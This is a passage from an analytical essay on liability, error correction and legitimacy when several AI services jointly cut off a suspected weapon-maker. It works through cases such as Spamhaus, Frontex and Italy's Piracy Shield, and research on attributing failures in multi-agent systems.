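The directive could give makers of a shield who want to limit their liability an incentive to set its threshold too low. If the shield misses a weapon, people die or fall ill, and their families can claim. Courts deciding whether a protective product was defective must also consider its failure to protect. But if the shield cuts off harmless laboratories, most of the losses fall on businesses, which cannot claim under the directive. A law that fixed the threshold at 80% would stop makers from setting it too low, but it might also protect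 them, because they are not liable for defects that result from complying with legal requirements.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to change their own laws. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so until Austria acts, a patient there would have to rely on the old statute, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could, or sue the state for the delay.

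The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped the laboratory more. It would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove carelessness involving AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a replacement in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies build and use their systems, and does not give victims a general right to damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Socialist members, discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

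Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that somebody else was more at fault. As Srinivasan points out, the law does not settle which company is liable when several companies' systems interact, so the five organisations could still blame one another at trial. Srinivasan suggests a rebuttable presumption against the developer of whichever agent coordinated the others, which in this case would be the combining organisation. That seems a sensible place to start because this organisation was best placed to test for overlap, although it is also bankrupt.

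### Legal protection for protectors

Protective systems often have legal immunities that ordinary products lack. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that pays for every false alarm but earns nothing extra for stopping an attack will act too rarely or leave the business.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996), best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, also protects companies that supply the technical means to block material that they or their users find objectionable. Kaspersky's security software blocked programs from Zango, a company that gave people free videos and games in return for viewing advertisements. Zango sued, and in 2009 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Kaspersky was immune. One judge agreed but worried that a company might use the immunity to block its competitors.

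Ten years later, the same court heard that complaint from Enigma, a security company. Its rival Malwarebytes had started flagging Enigma's programs as potential threats. The court ruled that the immunity does not cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it added that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a false statement of fact and not just an opinion. A company can therefore lose its immunity if it acts from bad motives, but may keep it if it makes an honest mistake. A service that blocks network traffic could probably rely on these cases, but the DNA supplier could not, because the statute is about access to online material.

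Companies that build a shield for the US government might have another defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that Boyle had been trapped because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

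- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

If a defence agency had approved the combining formula, including its assumption of independence, the combining organisation might meet all three conditions. The duty to warn covers only dangers the contractor knew about, so an organisation that never tested for overlap would have no duty to warn about it.

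The agency itself would be even harder to sue. Since 1946, the US government has allowed many claims over its employees' carelessness, but not over policy judgements, and setting a threshold at 80% is very likely a policy judgement. The government also remains immune from claims arising from combat in wartime or from injuries abroad.

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how these protections combine. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which had been fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims against both because the deaths resulted from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims,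 without accepting legal liability. The two governments negotiated this payment, and a private laboratory may not have that option.

### A list-maker and the mail operators

*e360 v. Spamhaus* is closer than these cases to protective action by many AI services. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, publishes a list of internet addresses it believes send spam. Internet providers can consult the list and refuse email from those addresses. Spamhaus listed e360, a small marketing company in Illinois, and providers blocked its messages. No single organisation decided to block e360's email everywhere, because Spamhaus itself blocked nothing and each provider controlled only its own customers' mail.

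The company e360 Insight sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with its existing and future contracts. As Judge Hamilton (2011) recounts in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Spamhaus first disputed the court's power over it, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The court therefore entered a default judgment and awarded $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement by e360's owner, David Linhardt. According to the later trial ruling, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $9,250,000 of that was for work e360 had hoped to win from prospective customers.

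Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. In 2007 the appeals court upheld the default judgment but cancelled the damages and an injunction, as FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007) summarises. All e360 had left to do was give a reasonable estimate of its losses, and it did this remarkably badly:

- Linhardt repeatedly failed to turn up to give evidence before the trial, and e360 missed a deadline for answering questions. It then named 16 new witnesses and raised its claim to $135 million. The trial judge excluded the witnesses and limited the claim to the original $11.7 million.
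- The figure kept changing. It was $122 million at the trial and $30 million in the closing argument, although e360 had earned only a fraction of such sums in its five years of business. The judge did not find Linhardt credible.
- The judge accepted only that e360 had lost three customers, who together paid about $27,000 a month, and that they would probably have stayed one more month. He awarded $27,000 for that and a dollar for each of the other two claims.
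- The appeals court then pointed out that $27,000 was revenue, not profit. Since e360 had not shown what its costs would have been, the court reduced this part of the award to a dollar as well, for a total of three.

The award fell because e360 could not prove its losses. Spamhaus lost on liability by default, so no court decided whether a list-maker is liable when other people act on its list. On similar facts, a laboratory with a ruined batch and proper accounts to prove the loss could recover far more than e360 did, or it could lose entirely if the defendant contested liability.

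e360 also sued Comcast, a large internet provider, for blocking its messages, but in 2008 a federal judge ruled for Comcast under Section 230. (The judge also remarked that many people would call e360 a spammer.) A victim could therefore find that the companies that blocked it are immune, while the list-maker is abroad and did no blocking.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would put most of the responsibility on the providers, on the view that anyone free to refuse a service is responsible for accepting it and for what they do with it. This fits mail operators reasonably well, since they chose the list and could have chosen another. It fits a DNA supplier less well if a regulator required it to follow the published probability. Burgess's approach would also give the list-maker, who is best placed to find errors in the list, little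 financial reason to look for them. Burgess allows for some of this, because negligence in offering a service can shift the blame back to whoever offered it.

Spamhaus also gave its list away online without recording who used it, so Judge Hamilton thought its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's emails the providers had blocked. If a shield published its probabilities as freely, its victims would have the same difficulty establishing how much harm it had done.

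### Shields run by several states

If governments run the services, the laboratory's own government may have to claim on its behalf under international law. Such claims usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as existing law. Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can hold each of them responsible. It may not recover more than it lost, and the responsible states can divide the cost among themselves.

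Nauru used this approach before the articles existed. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly administered the island, and phosphate mining had ruined much of its land. Nauru sued only Australia, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed without the other two. Australia settled for A$107 million the following year, and Britain and New Zealand each contributed A$12 million.

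Article 47 might not apply to a shield, because the states may have done different things. If one state runs a detector, a second combines the reports and a third cuts the laboratory off, those could be three acts instead of one. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), by André Nollkaemper and other scholars, cover this situation. Under them, states share responsibility if each commits a wrongful act and the acts together contribute to a single, indivisible injury. Each state then owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. This rule would work much like joint and several liability, but it is only a proposal and binds no state. It also requires every responsible state to have broken an obligation of its own, and a state that passes on an honest but mistaken estimate may not have broken any.

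A case against Frontex, the EU's border agency, offers a more practical precedent, because Frontex coordinates operations that national officers carry out. In October 2016, a Syrian family of six arrived on the Greek island of Milos and said they wanted asylum. Days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Turkey, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Joint return operations* (2025). The family sued Frontex. A lower court rejected the claim in 2023, reasoning that only Greece could decide whether to return someone, so Frontex could not have caused the harm.

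The Court of Justice largely overturned that ruling on 18 December 2025. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) held that Frontex had to check that a written, enforceable return decision existed for every passenger, even though it had no power to judge whether the decisions were right. Greece had sent only a list of people who had not applied for asylum. The court also held that Greece's liability for what happened on the flight did not rule out Frontex's. The family must still prove that the agency's failures caused their losses. They raised joint and several liability too late for the court to consider it, so nobody yet knows how Greece and Frontex would divide any damages.

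By analogy, an organisation that coordinates a shield could not avoid liability just by saying it never judged the target. It might have to make simple checks, such as whether two reports came from different sources. The analogy is imperfect because EU law required an individual decision about each passenger. If a similar law applied to a shield with no decider, the coordinator would have no decisions to check, and every cut-off would be unlawful.

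On the same day, the court also ruled on how much a claimant must prove. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, said that Greek police had put him back to sea in April 2020 while a Frontex aeroplane flew overhead. The lower court had dismissed his claim because he could not prove conclusively that he was there. According to the court's press release *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), requiring such proof could give the agency "de facto immunity", since police had taken the group's phones and Frontex probably held the relevant records. His statement and a press article were enough to oblige the lower court to obtain those records. A similar rule would greatly help a laboratory that has only a notice and a spoiled batch.

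The tougher approach may not apply beyond a state's borders. EU Law Analysis (2026) contrasts the Frontex rulings with *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights declared inadmissible. Rome's rescue centre had passed on a distress signal, and a Libyan ship had then taken some of the migrants back to Libya. The judges held that Italy did not have jurisdiction over the people at sea. A state that only sends an alert to a foreign operator could also argue that it lacked jurisdiction.

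Both Frontex cases went back to the lower court. *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (Salzano, 2026) described them as still pending on 6 November, ten years after the Syrian family's flight. In October the Commission had proposed to expand Frontex and let it help with returns from centres outside the EU. Salzano warns that some of these centres could be based on informal, non-binding agreements, which would make scrutiny harder.

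### Compensation funds

A no-fault fund would pay the laboratory without a lawsuit. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988. A tax on each dose finances it, and claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. In return, manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits. Vaccination is fairly similar to a shield because it protects nearly everyone but seriously harms a few, and it seems unfair to leave those few uncompensated.

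In the laboratory case, the five operators would pay into the fund before anything went wrong. The fund would give the laboratory 10 million once the cut-off had been shown to be wrongful, even if an operator had since gone bankrupt. The Product Liability Directive expressly allows national schemes to compensate people who cannot recover under it because nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money. But if a whole society benefits from a shield, there is a good case for taxpayers to contribute.

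The main objection to a fund is that it removes the incentive to take care. Suppose that a wrongful cut-off costs 10 million and has a 20% chance of happening each year. The combining organisation could reduce that chance to 5% by testing for overlap, at a cost of 0.5 million a year. The test is worthwhile because it saves an average of 1.5 million a year. But if the five operators share the fund's costs equally, the combining organisation gains only 0.3 million a year from the test, so it saves money by skipping the test.

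Evidence from road accidents is mixed. Some American states have no-fault car insurance, which limits drivers' liability for the injuries they cause. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), found that these laws led to more deaths. David Loughran had found no such effect in a 2001 report for RAND. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful anyway, because they can be hurt in a crash. The operators of a shield don't share the laboratory's loss, so a fund could reduce their care more than no-fault insurance reduces drivers' care.

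Like the complaints office, a fund could adjust the operators' shares after investigating, which would restore much of the incentive. It could also charge operators with poor records more, as car insurers do. Charging by record works less well if wrongful cut-offs are rare, because one payout in ten years is little evidence of which of five operators is careless. The fund would then have to inspect the operators' testing and base their contributions on what it found.

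## Whether errors can be noticed, undone and traced

A compensation fund can pay only for the wrongful cut-offs that somebody notices. Noticing is the first of five steps in correcting a shield's mistake:

1. Somebody notices that the action was wrong.
2. Somebody has standing to complain, which means that a body with power over the action must hear them.
3. Somebody can reverse the action.
4. Somebody finds the cause.
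5. Somebody changes the system so that the mistake does not recur.

Operators need the first three steps to undo a mistake, and the first and last two to prevent it from happening again. Both require someone to notice the mistake. If each step works 80% of the time, operators undo only about half of their mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and prevent about half from recurring. Having no single decider makes some of these steps harder and may make others easier. The best measurements come from a system that blocks football streams.

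### Piracy Shield

Italy launched Piracy Shield in February 2024 to stop illegal broadcasts of live sport, and later extended it to films and television series. It is not an AI system, but it divides a protective action among several organisations:

- A rights holder, such as the sports broadcaster DAZN, finds an illegal stream. It reports the internet address or domain name behind the stream and uploads evidence.
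- A platform run by AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, automatically checks that the report is complete and that the target is not on a list of protected sites.
- Internet providers collect the report from the platform and must block the target within 30 minutes.

Neither AGCOM nor the providers assess a report before the block, according to *90th Minute*, a study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues that was led from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The law makes the rights holder responsible for the report's accuracy.

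Piracy Shield does have deciders. DAZN considers a particular address, and its report is enough to get that address blocked. But one address can serve dozens of unrelated websites, which nobody considers. The system therefore wrongly blocks both addresses that someone considered and websites that no one did, which makes it a more useful example here than a system with no deciders.

AGCOM has a reasonable case for speed. In a reply published by the European Commission (2025), it cites the European Parliament's view that illegal sports streams do the most harm in their first 30 minutes. It also describes several safeguards. Before rights holders can use the platform, they must explain how they collect evidence. AGCOM tells them not to report shared infrastructure such as cloud storage, and they can withdraw a mistaken report within 24 hours. AGCOM itself does not consider whether a block was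 justified unless somebody complains.

### Who noticed the wrong blocks

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked targets and has refused requests for it. Since 2025 its website has let people look up one target at a time, which AGCOM considers transparent enough. The lookup helps only owners who already suspect that Piracy Shield has blocked them.

The Twente researchers found what looked like a copy of the full list on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. A note beside it claimed that the data were random. The researchers looked up the first 7,624 addresses by hand on AGCOM's website, checked the rest on a similar website run by Infotech, an Italian internet provider, and found that the list was genuine.

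| Target | Blocked at some point | Still blocked on 4 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | 10,918 | 10,766 |
| Domain names | 42,654 | 18,849 |

The researchers then searched about 262 million domain names, and 1.8 billion more from public security certificates, for any that depended on a blocked target but that no rights holder had reported. They found 6,712 that were completely blocked and 402 that were partly blocked. Only 1,931 of these 7,114 domains still responded when the researchers tried to load them. Of those, 617 had to do with streaming, so not all of the blocked domains were innocent. Another 510 had nothing to do with streaming, and the researchers could not classify the other 804.

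The 510 innocent websites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of them. Domains accidentally affected by Piracy Shield stayed that way for about 320 days on average. Prado, one of the researchers, writes in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that the median was also months long and that many owners did not know their sites were affected. The true number of innocent sites affected is probably higher, since the researchers could not see every domain. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026), which cites the 510 sites, reports that a member of AGCOM's board disputed the regulator's official figures in June 2026.

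A company harmed by a block may not learn what caused the harm. A Portuguese hosting company rented an IP address that Piracy Shield had blocked in February 2024, and in May the block disrupted 325 domains for 16 days. The company noticed because it lost email contact with its Italian customers. It solved the problem by getting a new address from its supplier, but it didn't find out about Piracy Shield until the researchers contacted it. The old address remained blocked for whoever rented it next.

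A decider who had to approve each block might have checked what else was on the address, but that would not have caught blocks that became wrong later. At least 453 addresses went onto the rental market after providers had blocked them, and 451 of those were still blocked in June 2025. Each block could have been correct when it was made, so someone would have had to check again to catch the later error. The experiments on shared tasks suggest that people may monitor results less closely when others could also have acted.

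Having several organisations involved did help in one way, because Infotech published its own records of the blocks, with the addresses partly hidden, and ran the website that the researchers relied on. If AGCOM had done all the blocking itself, the researchers might have had only AGCOM's own website to check the leaked list against.

### Complaining about a block

Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain to AGCOM within five days of a block. AGCOM then has ten days to decide, and a complainant who loses can go to court. Ten days is fast for a regulator, but the five-day limit makes the process nearly useless to somebody who finds out about the block months later. Under these rules, the Portuguese company's deadline would have passed about three months before its problems began.

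AGCOM's *Delibera n. 109/24/CSP* (2024) describes a complaint that did arrive in time. On 17 August 2024, DAZN reported a set of addresses for streaming Italian league matches. Two days later, the company Nanomid complained that it had not infringed anyone's copyright and asked AGCOM to prevent further blocks. AGCOM opened proceedings on 2 September and gave the parties three working days to respond. Nanomid did not respond, DAZN sent further evidence, and AGCOM rejected the complaint on 24 September, 36 days after receiving it.

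AGCOM may well have been right, since it re-examined DAZN's evidence and confirmed that somebody had been streaming matches from those addresses. But it also relied on Nanomid's failure to prove that the addresses had lawful uses. A company can usually prove what its own website does, but the vaccine laboratory would find it harder to prove that it was not making a weapon, particularly before anyone had told it what the detectors had flagged.

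A victim who knows about the block can at least complain to a single body, AGCOM, which hears every case regardless of who made the report. The complaints office proposed for the laboratory case would likewise give people one place to complain about a shield with no decider.

### Reversing a block

By June 2025, AGCOM and the rights holders had released only 152 of the 10,918 addresses, or 1.4%. They had released 56% of the domain names, but most of these releases had little to do with mistakes. The platform could initially hold only 18,000 names, and AGCOM told the Commission that it had made room by releasing names that were no longer active, at the request of those who had reported them.

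The quickest well-documented reversal was of the most conspicuous mistake. According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 400/24/CONS* (2024), DAZN filed a report at 18:56 on 19 October 2024 that included Google resources. One was a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Internet providers blocked it, and Italian users lost both services for several hours. DAZN withdrew the report shortly after midnight, and the providers lifted the block. Some users had trouble for another day because their providers' systems had stored the old instructions.

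This reversal took just over five hours, while the average accidental block lasted 320 days. It helped that millions of people use Google Drive, and that DAZN had chosen the target and could cancel its own report. The mechanic had no such audience and was not DAZN's chosen target. DAZN could still have withdrawn the report that covered the mechanic's address, but only within 24 hours, and it had no particular reason to look.

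A simpler remedy would be to let blocks expire automatically, which would end mistaken ones even if nobody noticed them. AGCOM's first draft of the rules limited each block to the duration of the match. Most respondents to the consultation objected, partly because temporary blocks would be harder to manage and partly because courts already ordered permanent ones, and AGCOM dropped the limit. Some internet providers had asked for addresses to be unblocked after a while if somebody else was using them lawfully. The law now lets AGCOM lift blocks after six months, mainly when the system is running out of room.

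In France, the regulator checked reports before blocking sites, and every block had an end date. Sommese and colleagues think the end dates are probably why there were few complaints about innocent sites being blocked. France has since passed a law allowing immediate blocking.

An expiry date suits protective actions with no single decider because it reverses mistakes without anyone having to complain or judge the case again. In the laboratory case, the supplier and the host could resume service after two days unless the detectors produced new evidence. This would be too late for the vaccine, but a forgotten entry would not keep the laboratory cut off for a year. The same expiry would reconnect a real weapon-maker if the detectors found nothing new, so it works best when the threat is brief, as with an illegal broadcast.

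### A warning for blocking and a fine for refusing

Four days after the Google Drive block, AGCOM concluded that DAZN's evidence was deficient because it did not show that an offence was under way or that the targets served only piracy. The Piracy Shield platform had accepted the report because its automatic check does not assess the merits. AGCOM formally warned DAZN not to do it again but did not fine it. Massimiliano Capitanio, an AGCOM commissioner, called the block a serious problem but repeatedly declined to say who was directly responsible, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk*, although AGCOM's decision named DAZN. It is unclear whether AGCOM has since fined anyone for a wrong block.

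Refusing to block has cost much more. Cloudflare, an American company whose network carries traffic for many websites, had good reason to distrust Piracy Shield. In the system's first weeks, a report against one Cloudflare address had made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block the targets rights holders had reported. Cloudflare did not comply, and AGCOM fined it about €14.2 million, which Advanced Television's *Italy* gives as 1% of the company's global turnover. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine.

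Cloudflare argued in court that AGCOM had no jurisdiction over it, had given it no hearing, and had ordered thousands of blocks without checking whether the reports were reliable. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reported in July 2026 that the regional administrative court in Rome had rejected all its claims as inadmissible, late or unfounded. Capitanio said the ruling confirmed that Piracy Shield was lawful. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare said it would appeal and complained that private parties could block legitimate content without meaningful checks.

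The two penalties are not directly comparable, because DAZN made one mistake and withdrew it the same night, while Cloudflare disobeyed an order for months. PPC Land adds that Cloudflare had ignored AGCOM's earlier letters and stayed away from its technical meetings. Still, a provider that doubts a report can see that refusing it is expensive and obeying it is free. If the DNA supplier faced the same choice, it would cut the laboratory off before checking the report, if it checked at all.

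### Finding the faulty service

Suppose the laboratory has its supplies back and an investigator wants to know what went wrong. Researchers have tested whether AI could work this out. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of records of teams of AI agents failing at tasks. It contains 184 failures, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). For each failure, human experts agreed on which agent had made the decisive mistake and at which step. Language models then had to identify both from the record.

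| How the model read the record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| One step at a time | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 30–52% | 7–24% |

The ranges cover records that included the correct answer to the task and records that did not. Random guessing would have found the right agent in 12% to 29% of cases, so the models did better than chance, but not well enough to justify blaming a particular agent. They identified the agent more often when given the whole record at once, perhaps because they had the full context, but found the exact step more often when given one step at a time.

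Later methods have much higher reported accuracy. *ASCon* (August 2026) reports identifying the right agent about 82% of the time and the right step about 64%. These figures come mostly from different data than the earlier ones, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the method. An inspectorate that suspended whichever service such a tool identified would still suspend the wrong one about 18 times in 100.

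A more basic difficulty is that the experiments usually assume one right answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the laboratory case, that might be the first detector's report, although the loss also required a second report and a combining service that never tested for overlap. Whoever compiled the list made the earliest error, but the shield's records might not mention them.

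*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this by letting experts give several valid answers for each of its 289 cases, which seems more realistic. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also has a measure that counts an answer as correct if it is within a few steps of the right one. This is sensible for a programmer fixing a single company's software, who will probably look at the neighbouring steps anyway. But in a shield, the neighbouring step may belong to a different company, so an answer that is slightly off could get the wrong company sued.

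The tools in these experiments also had the complete record of what every agent wrote. Someone investigating five rival organisations would first have to obtain each one's records and fit them together, so the cause is harder to find when there are several principals. The lack of a decider adds little to the difficulty, because a decider's signature on the cut-off would show who approved it, but the investigator would still have to find the list.

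### Records that reach the cause

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe what records an investigator would need. The records must show what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible, and the investigator must be able to trust them. Several of the measures they propose would suit a shield:

- **Attribution completeness** is the share of actions for which the records show the whole chain of responsibility. If a shield cuts off 100 laboratories and the records lead all the way back to the detectors' sources in 60 cases, its attribution completeness is 60%.
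- **Attribution chain depth** is the average length of the chain that an investigator can recover. If the DNA supplier recorded only that the combining service had sent it 84%, the chain would be short however carefully the supplier kept its records.
- **Policy decidability** is the share of rules for which the records can settle whether anyone broke them.
- **Integrity strength** runs from records that anyone can secretly alter to records with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify. In between are records that each contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that altering one breaks the links after it.

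They also prove that if a rule depends on a fact that no relevant record includes, nobody can determine from the records whether the rule was broken, whatever else they contain. Suppose a shield has a rule that two reports count separately only if they come from different sources. If the detectors never record their sources, no number of correctly signed entries will show whether the combining service broke that rule.

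Keeping good records need not slow a protective action much. In one test that Nian and colleagues cite, software that checked each action beforehand and signed a record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The software was more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of requests behind the action, and an investigator of the laboratory case would need that chain most. A signature also proves only that nobody has altered a record, so the detector's signed report of 70% could still be wrong.

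If records are missing, investigators can sometimes recover part of the chain. One method hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. It would not help with a detector that outputs only a number.

Most of these measures are still proposals. Nian and colleagues support them with evidence about security flaws, delays and recovery, but do not report the attribution completeness of any working network of companies. Inspectors could start measuring it with little effort by picking 20 cut-offs at random each month and trying to trace each one back to its sources.

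### Proving who broke the rules

Some computer networks make it possible to prove who cheated. A consensus protocol is a set of rules by which many computers agree on a shared record, such as a list of payments, even if some of them are dishonest. The protocol is safe if the computers never confirm two contradictory records. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith, 2017) describes accountable safety, which means that if the computers do confirm contradictory records, anyone can prove that voters with at least a third of the total deposits broke the rules.

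A simplified version has nine voters with equal deposits. Confirming a record takes six signed votes, and the rules forbid any voter from signing two contradictory records.

- If two contradictory records both get confirmed, each has at least six signatures, which makes at least 12 in total.
- There are only nine voters, so at least three of them must have signed both records.
- Their signatures prove it, and the network can confiscate their deposits.

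Casper needs a second rule for votes cast in different rounds. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng et al., 2021) shows that minor variants of the same protocol can differ widely in how many cheaters they expose, even when they are equally secure in other respects.

A shield could use this technique against some kinds of misconduct. If the combining service told the supplier that a laboratory's probability was 84% but told an inspector 30%, the two signed messages would prove its misconduct. No central authority would have to investigate, so the technique suits the Foresight Institute's network of mutually suspicious components well.

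A test that uses only the services' messages would find no fault in the laboratory case. The messages are the same whether the list is correct and the laboratory is making a weapon, or the list is wrong and it is making a vaccine. In both situations, the detectors send signed reports of 70%, the combining service publishes 84%, and the supplier and the host respond in the same way. The test must therefore give the same verdict in both, so it cannot be used to blame anyone for cutting off the vaccine laboratory without also blaming someone for stopping the weapon-maker, although they all followed the rules.

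The shield's makers could require detectors to sign a statement of their sources and the combining service to count a shared source only once. If the service then counted the list twice, the messages would prove it. This rule would make one kind of honest mistake a provable offence, but only after somebody had thought of that mistake. A detection company might also sign an incomplete statement in good faith because it didn't know that its data supplier uses the list. Somebody would have to look at the laboratory to discover that the list was wrong.

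### Changing the system

Finding the cause of an error is of little use unless somebody can act on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the AI agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or the agents meet on open networks with no central authority. In each successive situation, an organisation can fix less by itself.

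The number of organisations that must act to correct an error depends on the rule for combining services. In the laboratory case, the cut-off needed both reports, so either detection company could have prevented the mistake from recurring by dropping the faulty list. If one report had been enough, both companies would have had to drop it. If any one of 20 detectors using the same list could trigger a cut-off, 20 separate corrections would be needed, and a single company that ignored the warning could keep cutting off harmless laboratories. Missed threats are harder to correct when all 20 detectors must agree, because one detector that overlooks a certain kind of weapon will prevent the weapon's makers from being cut off until the detector's owner fixes it.

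A single principal could make all 20 corrections at once, but it could also refuse and so prevent correction for everybody. Italy's parliament and its regulator, AGCOM, had plenty of power over Piracy Shield, and used it both to undo blocks and to expand blocking. In October 2024, parliament required AGCOM to release old blocks in some circumstances. The same law allowed an address to be blocked if it served piracy "predominantly", where previously it had to do so exclusively, and extended the duty to block to more kinds of company. Giomi publicly called for AGCOM to suspend the platform, without success.

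### Whether independent operators catch each other's errors

Advocates of a multipolar shield could reply that its parts correct one another's errors before anyone has to complain, as redundant parts do in many machines. Suppose three detectors each wrongly flag 10% of harmless laboratories, and the shield cuts off a laboratory only if at least two detectors flag it. If the detectors' errors are independent, the shield wrongly cuts off 2.8% of harmless laboratories.

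Now suppose that half of each detector's false alarms come from a source they all share. That source alone makes all three flag 5% of harmless laboratories, and their separate errors bring the total to about 5.8%. Adding more detectors can remove almost all of what the separate errors contribute, but it cannot bring the total below 5%.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this kind of independence in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In 1,255 of a million tests, more than one version failed, which was far more often than independent errors would have produced. The students had apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

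AI services may be less independent than those students. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Buying detectors from different companies is therefore not enough. It would be better to also give them different kinds of evidence, such as purchase records for one and inspection reports for another, and test how often they are wrong together.

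Operators with independent judgement also have to be allowed to use it. Under Piracy Shield, many internet providers could in principle notice that a report named an address hosting many ordinary websites. But they had a legal duty to comply within 30 minutes and no formal way to challenge a report, so having many providers corrected almost nothing. The mail operators that used Spamhaus's list were in a better position because each could overrule the list for its own customers. If one operator accepted a company's messages and another refused them, the disagreement was a sign that something might be wrong.

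The claim holds when the operators' errors have different causes, when they can see enough of the evidence to disagree, and when questioning an action is no harder or riskier for them than going along with it. Whether it holds also depends on which errors matter most. Suppose five DNA suppliers judge each customer independently and each is right 95% of the time. A harmless laboratory will almost always find a supplier, since the chance that all five wrongly refuse it is about one in three million. But a weapon-maker also needs only one supplier, and the chance that at least one wrongly accepts its order is about 23%.

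## Whether such a shield can be legitimate

If a foreign company started policing the world's laboratories on its own initiative, the laboratories it cut off could ask what gave it the right, even if it made fewer mistakes than any government. Legitimacy means having the right to exercise power over people, and neither a low error rate nor obedience to the law guarantees it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this from a sociological sense of the word, in which an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has the right to rule. A shield's popularity therefore doesn't show whether it has that right.

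### Three accounts of legitimacy

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities normally earn their position by serving the people they direct. A body has authority over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by judging for themselves. A DNA supplier already has good reason not to supply weapon-makers. Suppose that, judging alone, it would turn away 6% of harmless customers and supply 20% of weapon-makers. Following the shield's published probabilities would halve both rates, to 3% and 10%. Raz would say that the supplier should follow the shield and not reopen the question with every order, because that would lose the benefit.

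Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz thought that a government's rules on drug safety might not bind an expert on drugs. A microbiologist who knows a customer's work well may have little reason to defer to a score. Authority may also not extend to obvious mistakes. Raz's example is a long sum in which exactly one number is a fraction. If the answer is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong, but an answer that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody checks every line. To the supplier, the laboratory's 84% was a mistake of this less obvious kind.

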